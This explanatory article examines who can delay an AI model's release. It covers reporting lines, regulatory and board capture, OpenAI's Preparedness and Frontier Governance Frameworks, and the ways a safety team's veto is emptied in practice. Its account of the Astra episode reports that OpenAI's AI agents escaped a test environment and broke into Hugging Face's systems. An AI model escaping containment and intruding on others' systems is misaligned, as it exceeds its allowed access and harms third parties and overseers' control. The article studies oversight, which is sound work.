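# Who can delay an AI release? Reporting lines, pay and board oversight of safety teams at AI developers

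## What is launch-delay authority, and what does it mean to capture it?

Launch-delay authority is the recognised power to hold back an AI model or product until it meets stated safety conditions. AI developers test their most capable models before release for severe risks, such as helping someone carry out a cyberattack or build a biological weapon. The larger developers also give launch-delay authority to a safety team, an executive or a committee of the board.

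Most people with the power to delay a launch work for the company that wants to launch. Some report to the executive whose launch they review, and that executive may set their pay, staffing and career prospects. So a company's written rules can grant this power and it can still have no effect. Bankers, auditors and scholars of government regulation faced the same problem long before AI companies, and much of the vocabulary for it comes from them.

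### From a finished model to a release

Calder, an invented developer, has just finished training a model. Real companies name and order the steps differently, but a release goes roughly like this.

The head of research picks a checkpoint (a saved version of the model) and gives it to the safety testers. This is the first point at which someone can cause a delay. A delay here can work against safety, because if training overruns and the launch date doesn't move, the testers have less time.

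The testers measure what the model can do in dangerous fields and how it behaves under pressure, sometimes with outside evaluators. They can delay the release by reporting that the results are inconclusive and asking for more time. In the mitigation stage that follows, engineers train the model to refuse certain requests, add filters, limit who may use it and protect its files from theft. The testers then check whether these safeguards work. Whoever sets the pass mark for the safeguards can also delay a launch, even without attending the meetings about it.

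Someone then has to write the case for release, and can refuse to. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) specifies much of what that case must contain for companies that sign it (GPAI stands for general-purpose AI). They commit to giving the EU's AI Office a detailed justification for treating the model's risks as acceptable, the conditions under which that justification would fail, and an account of how the company decided to proceed. The report is due by the time the model goes on the market, though the office can accept an interim version and wait up to 15 business days for the rest if it thinks the company is acting in good faith. This leaves the office little room to object before release, so any delay has to come from inside the company.

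At the go/no-go meeting, the heads of product, research, safety and security hear the case, and the chief executive or a delegate decides. If they can't agree, a default-hold rule keeps the release waiting for safety sign-off, while a default-launch rule lets it go ahead unless someone stops it. An override occurs when a more senior person launches against the safety function's recommendation. A board committee may be able to review the decision afterwards, if the rules leave enough time. Calder then opens the model to a few customers and later to everyone, and someone could still call for a delay at each stage.

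### Advising, delaying, vetoing, withdrawing

The claim that a safety team "can stop a launch" may refer to any of four powers.

The weakest form is the power to advise. Calder's safety head can tell the meeting that the model isn't ready, but the chief executive still decides. A power to delay for a fixed time, say 14 days, is stronger because she can use it without persuading anyone. The delay leaves time for more tests or a conversation with the board. A veto is launch-delay authority that the executives who want the launch can override only if someone outside that group, normally the board, agrees.

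Withdrawal is the power to pull a model that customers already use. It is more disruptive to exercise, since customers' products may stop working, and it has almost no effect once a company has published the model's files for download. Under the European Commission's code, a serious incident or near miss is grounds for reopening the written justification, but somebody at the company still needs the authority to pull the model.

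A veto also differs from a power of approval. The Basel Committee's *Corporate governance* (2026), a set of guidelines from the international body of bank supervisors, discusses chief risk officers who sit on the committee that approves large loans. An officer who has approved a loan is conflicted if she later needs to criticise it, so some banks let her block loans but not approve them. Default-hold creates a similar conflict, because the safety head's signature releases the model. She gains control of the timing, but she also approves a model she may later need to criticise.

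### What a reporting line controls

A reporting line is the link between an employee and the person who directs, appraises, pays and can remove them. Company charts usually show the main line as solid and a secondary one as dotted. Auditors distinguish functional reporting, to the body that controls the mandate, appointment and findings, from administrative reporting, to the body that handles daily management. Usage varies between companies, but the four lines typically work as follows.

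| Line | Tasks | Appraisal and pay | Budget | Dismissal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solid | Sets them | Decides | Decides | Decides or proposes |
| Dotted | Requests work, receives reports | An opinion at most | No say | No say |
| Functional, to a board | Approves the mandate and plan, receives findings | Should decide | Approves | Decides |
| Administrative, to an executive | Handles logistics and daily management | Handles the paperwork, sometimes more | Processes it | Should have no say |

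The functional row follows the practice of internal audit, the staff who check a company's own controls on behalf of its board. Under the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) model, the board hires and fires the chief audit executive, funds the audit plan and meets the executive without management in the room. The executive may also report to a senior manager for administrative purposes. The Basel Committee recommends a similar arrangement for a bank's chief risk officer, in which the board or its risk committee approves the appointment and any dismissal, and reviews and approves the officer's performance, pay and budget.

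The terms "functional" and "administrative" reporting don't settle who controls the bonus. Open Exam Prep's *3.2 Core Workflows and Decision Points*, a study guide for audit candidates, assigns the chief auditor's evaluation to the board. Financial Crime Academy's *Internal Audit Governance*, another training text, lists personnel evaluations and compensation as examples of administrative reporting. Neither text is an authority, but a company could adopt either reading and truthfully say that its safety head "reports functionally to the board", even though under the second reading an executive might write her appraisal.

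### One company, two charts

Suppose Calder plans to launch on a Tuesday. The Wednesday before, the safety head says the tests for cyber misuse are incomplete and asks for three more weeks. Who can dismiss her before Tuesday?

On the first chart, she reports to the head of product. He can dismiss her, perhaps after calling the chief executive and the personnel department, but he probably won't need to. He can give the review to a more accommodating deputy or hold the episode against her at bonus time, and she knows this when she decides how firmly to word her objection.

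On the second chart, a board committee appoints her, appraises her and sets her pay, while the chief executive handles administrative matters. The head of product can complain to the committee about her objection, but he can no longer remove her. She still depends on management for a good deal. Research allocates the computing time for her tests, her staff may want their next job in product, and the committee may know little about the launch beyond what the chief executive has told it.

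A third option is to put safety under research. This gives safety staff early sight of the model and daily contact with the people who built it. Although researchers don't sell anything, research leaders have launch goals of their own. They may want to publish before a rival does, to see two years of work in use, or to free staff and computing power for the next model. The European Commission's code lists both research and product development as core business activities that may produce systemic risk, meaning large-scale harm from the most capable models.

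### The three lines model

Auditors and bank supervisors classify these roles using the three lines model. The first line takes and manages risks in its work. The second line consists of specialists who monitor and challenge the first. The third line is internal audit, which checks both and reports to the board. *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance* (2023) applies the model to AI companies, with the department that develops and operates the AI system as the first line, the risk management department as the second and internal audit as the third. Under this model, research and product at Calder are the first line and the safety team is the second.

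The third line exists because the board would otherwise have to rely on the second line's own account of risk. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) describes a chief risk officer who reports the current level of risk and a chief audit executive who tells the board how far it can trust those reports. The auditor provides assurance, which means independently checking that the safety work took place and that its conclusions hold, and reporting the result to the board.

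The Basel Committee and the IIA have described the second line's independence differently. The Basel Committee groups risk management, compliance and internal audit together as control functions, staff who check risks that others take, and describes their responsibility as independent from management. The IIA's previous position paper, replaced in July 2026, allowed second-line leaders to report directly to the board. But it held that their roles are "never fully independent from management", whatever the reporting lines, because supporting and challenging the first line is part of how management makes decisions. Mims (2026), in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*, reports that the new version keeps the core structure.

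The IIA reasons that internal auditors stay independent by keeping out of management's decisions, and whether to launch is a management decision. If Calder gave its auditor the veto, she could no longer give the board independent assurance about launches. The veto therefore has to belong to the board or to the second line, which in the IIA's view is never fully independent of the executives it challenges.

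The European Commission's code contains a version of the same scheme. It presumes that a signatory has allocated responsibility properly if four conditions hold:

- A board committee or another suitable independent body oversees the management of systemic risk.
- Executives who run the risky activities, such as the head of research or head of product, own the risk.
- At least one other executive, who must not also run research or product, supports and monitors the work.
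- Someone such as a head of internal audit provides assurance to the board or another independent body.

The code sets lighter terms for smaller companies. If Calder's only executive in charge of monitoring safety were its head of product, Calder would fall outside the presumption, but it could still try to show that its arrangement was suitable. The code does not expressly include a power to stop a release in any of the four responsibilities.

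### Two kinds of capture

A checking body is captured when it comes to serve the interests of those it checks. The idea comes from the study of government regulators. Political scientists such as Samuel Huntington and Marver Bernstein described such agencies in the 1950s, and the economist George Stigler proposed a theory to explain them in 1971. He treated regulation as a product that industries buy with campaign money and political support because it can keep out competitors and hold up prices. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in his 1971 article.

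Stigler's remarks on the Interstate Commerce Commission, the American railroad regulator that critics accused of serving the railroads, apply well to safety teams. He thought it pointless to preach to the commissioners. Getting a different commission, he wrote, would require changing its political support and rewarding the commissioners on a basis unrelated to their services to the railroads. At Calder, that means looking at who pays the safety head before looking at her character.

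*Regulatory Capture* (Dal Bó, 2006) reviews later models of how capture happens through revolving doors (officials moving between the agency and the industry), lobbying through control of information, and outright pressure. Each of these routes is more direct inside a single company. For example, a safety reviewer who hopes for a product job can move to one without changing employers.

One well-known weakness of capture theory is that a decision that benefits an industry may have been made for the public's sake. Stigler found that American states where railroads ran shorter routes, and so competed more with trucks, set stricter limits on truck weights, and he attributed this to the railroads' influence. Carrigan and Coglianese relay another explanation, which is that sparsely populated states have longer rail routes and heavy trucks endanger fewer people there, so a regulator who cared only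 about the public might have set the same limits. Similarly, if a safety team has approved ten launches in a row, the executives may have captured it, or all ten models may have been fit to release. Telling which requires some evidence about the models themselves. Carrigan and Coglianese also note the objection that officials often believe in their agency's mission and don't act from self-interest alone, which is surely true of many people who choose to work on AI safety. A 2021 essay in ProMarket even suggested that it might be time to retire the word "capture".

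Board capture is the capture of a board of directors by the managers it oversees, through information, appointments, money or dependence. The idea developed separately, in the study of executive pay. In 1932 Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means observed that top executives of large American companies had almost complete discretion while in office. Bebchuk and Fried built on that in *Executive Compensation as an Agency Problem*, arguing that boards of listed companies with scattered shareholders cannot be expected to bargain at arm's length with managers, who therefore have substantial influence over their own pay. Core, Guay and Thomas offer counter-arguments in *Is U.S. CEO Compensation Inefficient Pay without Performance?*. *Executive Compensation and Corporate Governance in the United States* cites evidence that boards do monitor their chief executives, and adds that at more than 98 percent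 of large American companies, most shareholders backed the executive pay policy in the 2011 votes. That is a fair reply about pay, but it would be less reassuring about safety, since shareholders generally profit from a launch too. The original argument also concerns listed companies without a controlling owner, so it applies to a privately held AI developer only by analogy.

If executives capture Calder's safety team, the team still attends the meeting and signs the form. It keeps formal authority, the right to decide, but the executives now have real authority, effective control over the decision. An alert board could notice and fix this by replacing the safety head or changing her reporting line. If the executives have also captured the board, nobody inside the company is left to do that. The safety head's solid line to the board in the second chart then offers no protection. Suppose the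 chief executive picks the committee's members and writes their briefings. On that Wednesday he can ask them to replace a safety head who has become "difficult", and they may well agree.

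## Who can stop a release at each major AI developer?

At OpenAI, the chief executive decides whether to release a model or picks someone else to decide. A group of staff first advises on the risk, and the board can reverse the decision. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI write their own rules, which may differ from OpenAI's.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (second version, April 2025) contains the company's own rules for severe risks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and the European Union. The chain of command is in the older document, in an appendix of about a page.

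### What the Preparedness Framework covers

OpenAI defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It tracks three AI abilities that could lead to such harm: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research.

OpenAI sets two thresholds for each ability. A model at the High threshold significantly increases an existing risk, for example by helping someone with basic technical training make a known biological weapon. A model at the Critical threshold creates a new kind of risk. In cybersecurity, that could mean finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical model needs them during development.

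The rules cover every frontier model (one of the most capable at the time) that OpenAI plans to release. They also cover large changes to an existing model, such as publishing its files, and some AI agents that only OpenAI staff use. If it's unclear whether a model is covered, the decision goes to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), which is made up of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. This is one of the few questions on which SAG formally makes the final decision.

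### From test results to a decision

OpenAI's staff first run automated tests on the model and compare the results with scores the company chose in advance as signs that a model may have reached a threshold. Staff put the results into a Capabilities Report. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) then decides whether the model has crossed the threshold or more evidence is needed, such as a laboratory study or attempts by experts to misuse the model. OpenAI says it has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold because it couldn't rule that out.

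A second document, the Safeguards Report, describes the ways the release could cause severe harm, the protections against each, how well those protections work and how much risk remains. SAG can then recommend release, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards insufficient and suggest changes. OpenAI tells SAG to "strive" to make its requests "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". This is sensible engineering advice, but members could also take it as a hint not to object too firmly.

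The recommendation goes to "OpenAI Leadership", defined in the framework as the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. That person accepts or rejects the recommendation, decides how much remaining risk is acceptable and makes the go/no-go decision. Leadership can also decide without SAG, which under the framework "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'".

Of the four powers that a safety team might have, SAG has only the power to advise. It can't impose even a short delay. Suppose it reads a Safeguards Report on the Wednesday before a Tuesday launch, as Calder's safety head did, and asks for three more weeks of testing. Under the procedure, the chief executive can agree, or he can decide on Monday that the existing evidence is good enough, accept the remaining risk and launch on time. SAG also can't withdraw a model that customers already use. If new evidence shows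 that a released model is more dangerous than OpenAI thought, SAG can review it urgently, but leadership still decides what to do.

OpenAI's filibuster clause lets leadership go ahead without the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) at any time and for any reason. There is a reasonable case for the clause, because without it a staff group could block a launch just by failing to meet, and nobody would have to defend the delay. But OpenAI could have solved that problem with a much narrower rule, such as letting leadership proceed if SAG hasn't answered within 14 days.

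Leadership also appoints SAG's members and its chair. Members serve one-year terms that leadership may renew, so it can remove a difficult member by not renewing their term. The chair makes the group's final decisions, so if members disagree, the chief executive receives the view of someone he or his designee chose. The framework doesn't name the members. *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*, an article from April 2025, quotes a spokesperson as saying that Sandhini Agarwal had led SAG for two months. The chair rotates, so someone else may hold the post now.

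OpenAI's board sits above the chief executive, and its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) reviews release decisions. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) gave the committee, along with the full board, authority to delay a release. *Not For Private Gain* (2026), a report by two advocacy groups that follow OpenAI's restructuring, notes that the SSC can now require a halt and that its chair testified to two formal requests for delay.

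Another check is that OpenAI employees can ask for a summary of the test results and of SAG's recommendation, with limits for very sensitive material. If the chief executive launched a model against SAG's advice, an employee who asked might find out. The public probably wouldn't, because OpenAI's list of what it will publish includes its reasons for deploying a model but not SAG's recommendation.

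### Is it default-hold?

OpenAI commits not to deploy a High model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but the chief executive can decide that this condition has been met without SAG's signature. The rule is therefore not a true default-hold, which would stop the launch if SAG said nothing.

OpenAI can also relax the safeguards it requires if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones, on the theory that the danger already exists. It must confirm that this has happened, conclude that relaxing its safeguards won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly and stay more protective than the other developer. These requirements do limit OpenAI, but it decides for itself whether it has met them, probably soon after a competitor's launch.

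OpenAI's framework covers internal use unevenly. For a model with High cyber ability, it requires safeguards against misbehavior by the model itself before staff use it on a large scale. For a model with High ability to speed up AI research, it lists only security controls, even though such a model would be used mostly inside the company. At the Critical threshold, the rules also cover development.

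OpenAI has since adopted something closer to default-hold for training. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system that monitors powerful models as they train and as staff test them with tools. If the system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that it's a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, and they don't need the chief executive's permission. OpenAI hasn't given SAG anything like this power over a launch.

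### What the May 2026 framework changed

The advocacy groups behind Not For Private Gain call OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework a "watered-down version" of its older Preparedness Framework. When OpenAI (2026) announced the new framework, it said the Preparedness Framework was still "the foundation" and the new one applied relevant parts of it to legal requirements. By that account, OpenAI hasn't dropped anything, since both documents remain in force.

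Several of the groups' criticisms are correct. The newer document has no rule that halts development at the Critical threshold. It mostly covers models that OpenAI releases to the public, and includes internal use only in some cases, for the risk that a model evades human oversight. It also reduces SAG's role from judging whether the safeguards are sufficient to making recommendations that inform a written justification for the release.

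The groups' complaint about outside testing is weaker, because neither document obliges OpenAI to let an outsider test a particular model. They object that OpenAI committed in the older text to working with third parties, but says in the newer one that it "may" seek outside input. The older commitment applies only if OpenAI thinks a model warrants such testing, and then only "when available and feasible".

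The newer framework also covers more risks. It counts those that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage in a single incident, a far lower threshold than thousands of deaths. It includes manipulation of the public, which OpenAI had removed from the Preparedness Framework in April 2025, and nuclear and radiological weapons, which OpenAI had moved to a list for further research. However, OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and thinks monitoring for it after release may work better than testing beforehand.

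Under the newer rule, OpenAI doesn't deploy a model without further safeguards if the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. The rule doesn't specify who decides what's acceptable, but a separate section covers responsibility. It makes one OpenAI company responsible for compliance in the United States and another, in Ireland, responsible in the EU, with the Irish company's board overseeing risk for EU purposes. For more detail on who approves a deployment, the section refers to the appendix of the Preparedness Framework.

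According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI faces penalties under California law if it breaks the newer framework. It isn't clear whether the framework's reference to the older appendix makes the appendix enforceable too. If it doesn't, the rules about who decides are only company policy.

The EU code presumes that at least one executive outside research and product monitors the risk. The responsibility section of OpenAI's public document names companies and a board, but no such executive. That document only summarizes the framework OpenAI keeps under the code, so the full version may name one.

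The two frameworks also have different procedures for changing their rules. OpenAI's legal department manages changes to the newer framework and presents important ones to the SSC and the Irish board "for oversight". For the older framework, SAG recommends changes and the chief executive or his designee decides, under the standard decision process. The person who approves launches therefore has a large say in the conditions for approving them.

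### Astra and the promised revision

Astra was the first model to test the rules for Critical risks. In April 2025 OpenAI had no Critical models and expected to update the framework before it built one. It hadn't yet worked out what safeguards such a model would need, and its rule was to "halt further development" until it had specified them.

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Soon after, on 7 August, OpenAI concluded that Astra, then unreleased, might have Critical cyber ability. On 18 August it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI said it needed the time to secure its research systems and extend its monitoring,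 and promised to "evolve our Preparedness Framework" to bring the new safeguards together.

According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model met the Critical threshold. OpenAI had not updated its framework since April 2025. The advocacy groups object that OpenAI was improvising its safeguards "at the moment of need" instead of drawing them from standards it had already set.

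OpenAI can argue that it didn't break its own rule, because the rule requires it to specify safeguards but doesn't say where. By 18 August the company had publicly described stricter isolation, limits on network access and closer monitoring for Astra. It had also written only that it "expected" to update the framework first, which is weaker than a promise. Still, the critics seem right about the rule's purpose. Setting the standard before building the model is supposed to stop a company from choosing one that its existing safeguards happen to meet.

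It's not clear whether OpenAI has published the promised revision. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that companies should have to document the safety of a frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it, and said that OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify such practices. OpenAI's November post *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a new sequence in which a model needs one safety review to move from research to internal use and another to move from there to public release. This would fill some of the gaps on internal use. But a blog post is easier to change than a framework, and this one doesn't replace the appendix that says who decides.

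OpenAI also writes in the November post that its determinations "may be reviewed" with SAG, whereas under the Preparedness Framework SAG reviews every deployment in scope. Perhaps OpenAI wrote "may" only because its determinations include many smaller decisions that the framework never covered. It could also mean that SAG's review has become optional, which would be a serious change.

In the same post, OpenAI cites its decision to hold back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, as evidence that it takes the time to meet its safety standards. The decision is decent evidence that its leaders were willing to delay a release in 2026, but weaker evidence about whether anyone could have forced them to. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state of California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that its internal culture puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety.

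### OpenAI's answers side by side

The table compares the two frameworks as written.

| Question | Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Who assesses the risk? | OpenAI staff run the tests, SAG judges the results | OpenAI, sometimes with outside experts |
| Who recommends? | SAG | SAG, and outside experts where available |
| Who decides? | The chief executive or a designee | Refers to the older framework |
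| Who can override SAG? | The chief executive or a designee | Refers to the older framework |
| Who can reverse the decision? | The board | Refers to the older framework; the Irish board oversees risk for the EU |
| To whom does the safety head report? | Not published | Not published |
| Is it default-hold? | Release waits for adequate safeguards, but not for SAG's approval | Release waits until risk is acceptable |
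| Does it cover internal use? | Some agents, High cyber models in large-scale use, all Critical models | Only in some cases |

The missing reporting line is a significant gap because that person's manager may also want the launch. The line may also have changed recently. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes the report.

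When OpenAI's chief executive decides on a release personally, he is also responsible for the launch, the company's revenue and its position against competitors, as well as for safety. If he delegates the decision, the framework places no limit on whom he may choose. He could pick the head of safety, or he could pick the head of product, who would then rule on SAG's objections to his own launch.

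## How can a safety team keep its authority on paper and lose it in practice?

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can only advise, so the chief executive can launch a model over its objections. Suppose Calder, the invented developer, gives its safety head a veto that only the board can override. She could still approve dangerous models, even if everyone follows the rules and nobody overrules her. This can happen in several ways, most of which look like ordinary management.

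### The launch date comes before the test results

Calder's chief executive promises investors a spring release. Marketing books an event, and a large customer plans its own product around the date. Then training overruns by five weeks. Nobody wants to move the launch, so the company cuts testing from six weeks to one. The safety head finds nothing serious in that week and approves the release.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that ten of every 100 models have a serious flaw. Six weeks of testing finds nine of the ten, one week finds four, and Calder fixes every flaw the testers find. With six weeks of testing, 1 percent of launches are flawed. With one week, 6 percent are. The shorter testing makes a flawed launch six times as likely, even though the safety head keeps her veto.

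*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 25 people, most of them current or former responsible-AI staff at technology companies. Responsible AI mostly deals with fairness, privacy and transparency. Interviewees said that product managers resisted recommendations that were likely to delay a launch, and that leaders set launch dates to beat investors' expectations. Product teams often consulted responsible-AI staff only after training the model, when changes were hardest to make. One interviewee found the teams friendly but recalled the typical answer as "We don't have time for this, we have to get to launch."

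The researchers contacted more than 150 people for those 25 interviews, and many declined because of non-disclosure agreements. The sample may therefore lean towards people with a grievance, although some people with the worst stories may have been unable to talk.

Competition can make the deadline harder to move. *Risk Management Failures* (Bouvard and Lee, 2016) models financial firms that race each other for trading opportunities. Time pressure makes risk management more costly, and firms that abandon it add to the time pressure on the others. The firms can end up with too little risk management overall, even though each may be making a sensible choice for itself. If AI developers are in a similar race, Calder's chief executive could be right that a five-week delay would lose him customers, and a more conscientious chief executive would face the same problem.

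### The people under review hold the evidence

Even with six weeks, the safety head depends on other people for much of her information. Researchers know which early versions of the model misbehaved and which tests they ran before choosing the ones in the report. The product team knows how customers are likely to use it. If they leave the awkward results out of the summary they send her, she has no particular reason to use her power to veto the launch.

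*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) presents an economic model of this problem. A superior and a subordinate must choose one of several projects, or none. The projects look identical at first, and each person spends effort trying to learn what each project would yield. The superior succeeds with probability $E$ and the subordinate with probability $e$.

If the superior succeeds, she picks her favorite project, which earns her a profit of $B$. If only the subordinate succeeds, he proposes his own favorite. She approves it, because choosing blindly could be worse. His favorite earns her $\alpha B$ on average, where $\alpha$ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how well their interests match. If neither of them learns anything, they do nothing. Her expected payoff is

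$$EB + (1-E)\,e\,\alpha B - g(E)$$

where $g(E)$ is the cost of her effort. The middle term covers the cases in which the subordinate has real authority, which happens with probability $(1-E)e$. If Calder's safety head learns enough to judge 20 percent of launches for herself, and the product team understands 90 percent of them, the product team has real authority over 72 percent of launches.

Aghion and Tirole also ask when a subordinate will share information that makes the superior's investigation easier. He shares it if he expects to gain more from a well-informed superior than from getting his own way. If their interests are far enough apart, he withholds it, and he would share more if his superior could not overrule him. This is a serious argument against giving safety staff a veto, because researchers who talk freely to a safety adviser may become guarded once she can stop their launch.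 Calder could reduce the problem by giving her direct access to the test logs, but she would still miss what people used to tell her in casual conversation.

### The burden of proof moves

In the basic version of Aghion and Tirole's model, the superior approves a project she knows nothing about because even the project her subordinate prefers does her some good. That assumption is reasonable for a choice between two product features, but much less so for a launch that could hurt people. In a footnote, they consider the case where one project would cause the superior a loss. She can then refuse to approve anything until the subordinate gives her evidence that rules out the harmful project.

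This only works with hard information, meaning evidence she can verify, such as test results her staff can reproduce. An engineer's assurance that the model is fine would not qualify.

The footnote describes something close to default-hold, since the people who want the launch have to show that it's safe. Near a deadline, however, the safety team can end up having to show that it's dangerous. On the Wednesday before launch, Calder's safety head says that the tests are incomplete. The head of product asks what she has found so far. She answers that she hasn't found anything yet, and everyone moves on to the next item.

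The table shows what the change does if each of the same 100 models gets one week of testing before the planned date. It covers three rules Calder might apply on that date.

| Rule at the deadline | Models launched on the date | Flawed launches in the end |
|---|---|---|
| Launch unless the testers can prove a flaw | 98 | 8 |
| Launch unless the testers have found a flaw | 96 | 6 |
| Hold until the chance of a flaw is below 2 percent | 0 | 1 |

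The figures for the first rule assume that the testers can prove only half of the flaws they find within a week, and that the executives ignore the rest. Under the third rule, Calder can't launch after one clean week, because six of the 96 remaining models are flawed, a chance of about 6 percent. If the results are still clean after all six weeks, one of the 91 remaining models is flawed, or about 1 percent, and Calder can launch. In the first week, the testers did the same work and got the same results under every rule.

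One of Ali and colleagues' interviewees faced an extreme version of the first rule as a doctoral intern at a large company that made its money from the time people spent on its platform. His team had to show that the company would lose more money by leaving a harmful feature alone than by slowing it down. He never saw evidence that strong, and the company's data systems weren't set up to produce it. His internship lasted three months, so he couldn't say how often the company acted on weaker evidence.

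### The release becomes "minor"

Companies such as OpenAI reserve their full safety review for new models and large changes to existing ones, so somebody has to decide which changes are large. If a product manager makes that decision at Calder, he can avoid the review by calling a new model a preview, a regional test or an update. A month later he can expand the test from 1,000 customers to 10,000, and then to everyone. Each step looks like a modest extension of the last, and the safety head can't veto the launch because nobody sends it to her for review.

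There is little interview evidence for this mechanism, and Ali and colleagues report no case of it. The closest evidence is in *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2020), which draws on interviews with 26 practitioners at 19 organizations in late 2019. One practitioner, who worked on prototypes for particular regions, said staff had to step in to make clear that these were never meant for wider use. This shows how a release labeled as small can grow beyond that label, but not that anyone chose the label to avoid a review. OpenAI's rule that the Safety Advisory Group settles unclear cases is a sensible protection, as long as someone tells the group about them.

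### Testing runs short of money and computing power

Calder's executives may approve an excellent test plan but not provide enough computing power to carry it out. The company also needs that computing power to train its next model and serve customers. If the head of research decides who gets it, the safety tests may wait in a queue during the busiest weeks before a launch. The testers then drop some experiments or run them on an older checkpoint. Their report lists fewer problems because they tested less thoroughly, and an executive who reads only the summary may take that as good news.

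In Aghion and Tirole's model, this makes it harder for the superior to inform herself, so she learns less ($E$ falls) and real authority passes to the subordinate. The same thing happens if she has too many projects to supervise. A safety team that has to review 40 launches a year with enough staff for ten will approve most of them based on what the product teams wrote.

Ali and colleagues found this problem with money and staff time, though they don't mention computing power. Some companies had no funds for collecting better data or no people free to run a fairness evaluation. Ethics staff would then try to persuade the product team to pay from its own budget, which meant asking a product manager to fund work that might delay his launch. The intern's team had three bosses in his three months there, and such reorganizations set ethics staff back because they relied on personal relationships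 to get anything done.

### The reviewer wants her next job

Calder's testers may want their next job in product, and the head of product may have a say in their appraisals. This can influence even honest testers. One who expects to apply for a product job next year may describe a borderline result as "within the expected range".

Banks have a similar problem. In *Financial Risk Management* (2009), Landier, Sraer and Thesmar asked when an independent risk manager fails to restrain a trader. In their model, the trader proposes one of two investments and the risk manager approves or rejects it. The investments have the same expected value at the outset, but one has a larger possible gain and a larger possible loss. The trader shares in gains but not in losses, so she leans towards the riskier one. The trader and the risk manager then both see a signal about which investment will pay off, and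 this signal is right more often than not.

The risk manager approves an investment if his own expected reward is greater than the cost of the capital it would tie up. He is therefore less likely to approve an investment that the signal counts against. If the trader expects a rejection, she proposes the sound investment in the first place. When the signal favors the safer investment, she goes along with it if

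$$\theta\,F(\theta h_2)\,g_2 > (1-\theta)\,F((1-\theta)h_1)\,g_1$$

Here $\theta$ is the chance that the signal is right, $g$ is the trader's reward if the investment succeeds, and $h$ is the risk manager's. Investment 1 is the riskier one and investment 2 is the safer one. $F$ converts the risk manager's expected reward into a chance of approval.

Suppose the signal is right 70 percent of the time, the risk manager earns the same for either investment, and his chance of approving is proportional to his expected reward. The trader then proposes the safer investment unless the riskier one would pay her more than 5.4 times as much. If the risk manager earns twice as much for the riskier investment, that limit drops to 2.7. If he earns the same for either investment but the signal is right only 60 percent of the time, the limit is 2.25. He has the same power to reject in all three cases.

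Landier and colleagues show more generally that the risk manager's check on the trader weakens when either of them earns more from success, or when the riskier investment becomes riskier still. They then let the trader offer the risk manager something in return for approval, such as a job on the trading floor. Such an offer can sway a risk manager who would otherwise have kept the trader honest, and the danger grows as the trader's possible gain rises relative to the risk manager's. A flat salary therefore doesn't protect the independence of Calder's safety staff if product executives can offer them better jobs.

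The bank can counter the trader's bias by charging her more for capital when the signal goes against her choice. In the model, a high enough charge always works, but a bank relying on weak information or overoptimistic market prices may set the charge too low. Calder could similarly demand stronger evidence for any AI model with worrying early test results, but if those tests were poor, it might demand too little.

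The model is a theory, and the support offered for it is mostly anecdotal. For example, Société Générale's inquiry into a huge fraudulent trading loss in 2008 mentioned collusion by an employee who processed the trader's deals. The AI case is also worse because people outside the company may suffer most of the harm from a bad release. A bank's owners pay for much of a bad trade, so they have a reason to keep the risk manager strong.

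### Reviewers stop objecting

Every objection uses up some goodwill. After losing a few, Calder's safety head starts objecting only when she thinks she can win. Her staff notice which findings she raises and stop writing up the others. Eventually the company can truthfully report that no executive has overruled her in two years.

One interviewee told Ali and colleagues that being loud about "putting more brakes on it" was risky. Another left his company because he expected to have to tell teams to cancel a launch, with no protection if they turned on him. Some ethics staff stopped dealing with indifferent or hostile teams and worked only with those that welcomed them, which is understandable but could leave the least careful teams with less scrutiny than the others.

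When a safety reviewer stops raising concerns, product managers may not raise them either. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025) found that product managers saw themselves as guardrails rather than gatekeepers, and that they cited uncertainty, diffused responsibility and a lack of incentives as the main barriers to using generative AI responsibly. They tended to assume that someone else was handling responsible use, especially if their leaders didn't stress that teams shared the responsibility. As a result, a problem that several people have noticed may never be discussed.

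Aghion and Tirole suggest counting how often superiors overrule subordinates as one way to measure real authority, but warn that the count needs correcting for self-censorship. If none of a safety team's objections have been overruled, the team may have stopped raising them, or product teams may be fixing problems early because they expect a veto.

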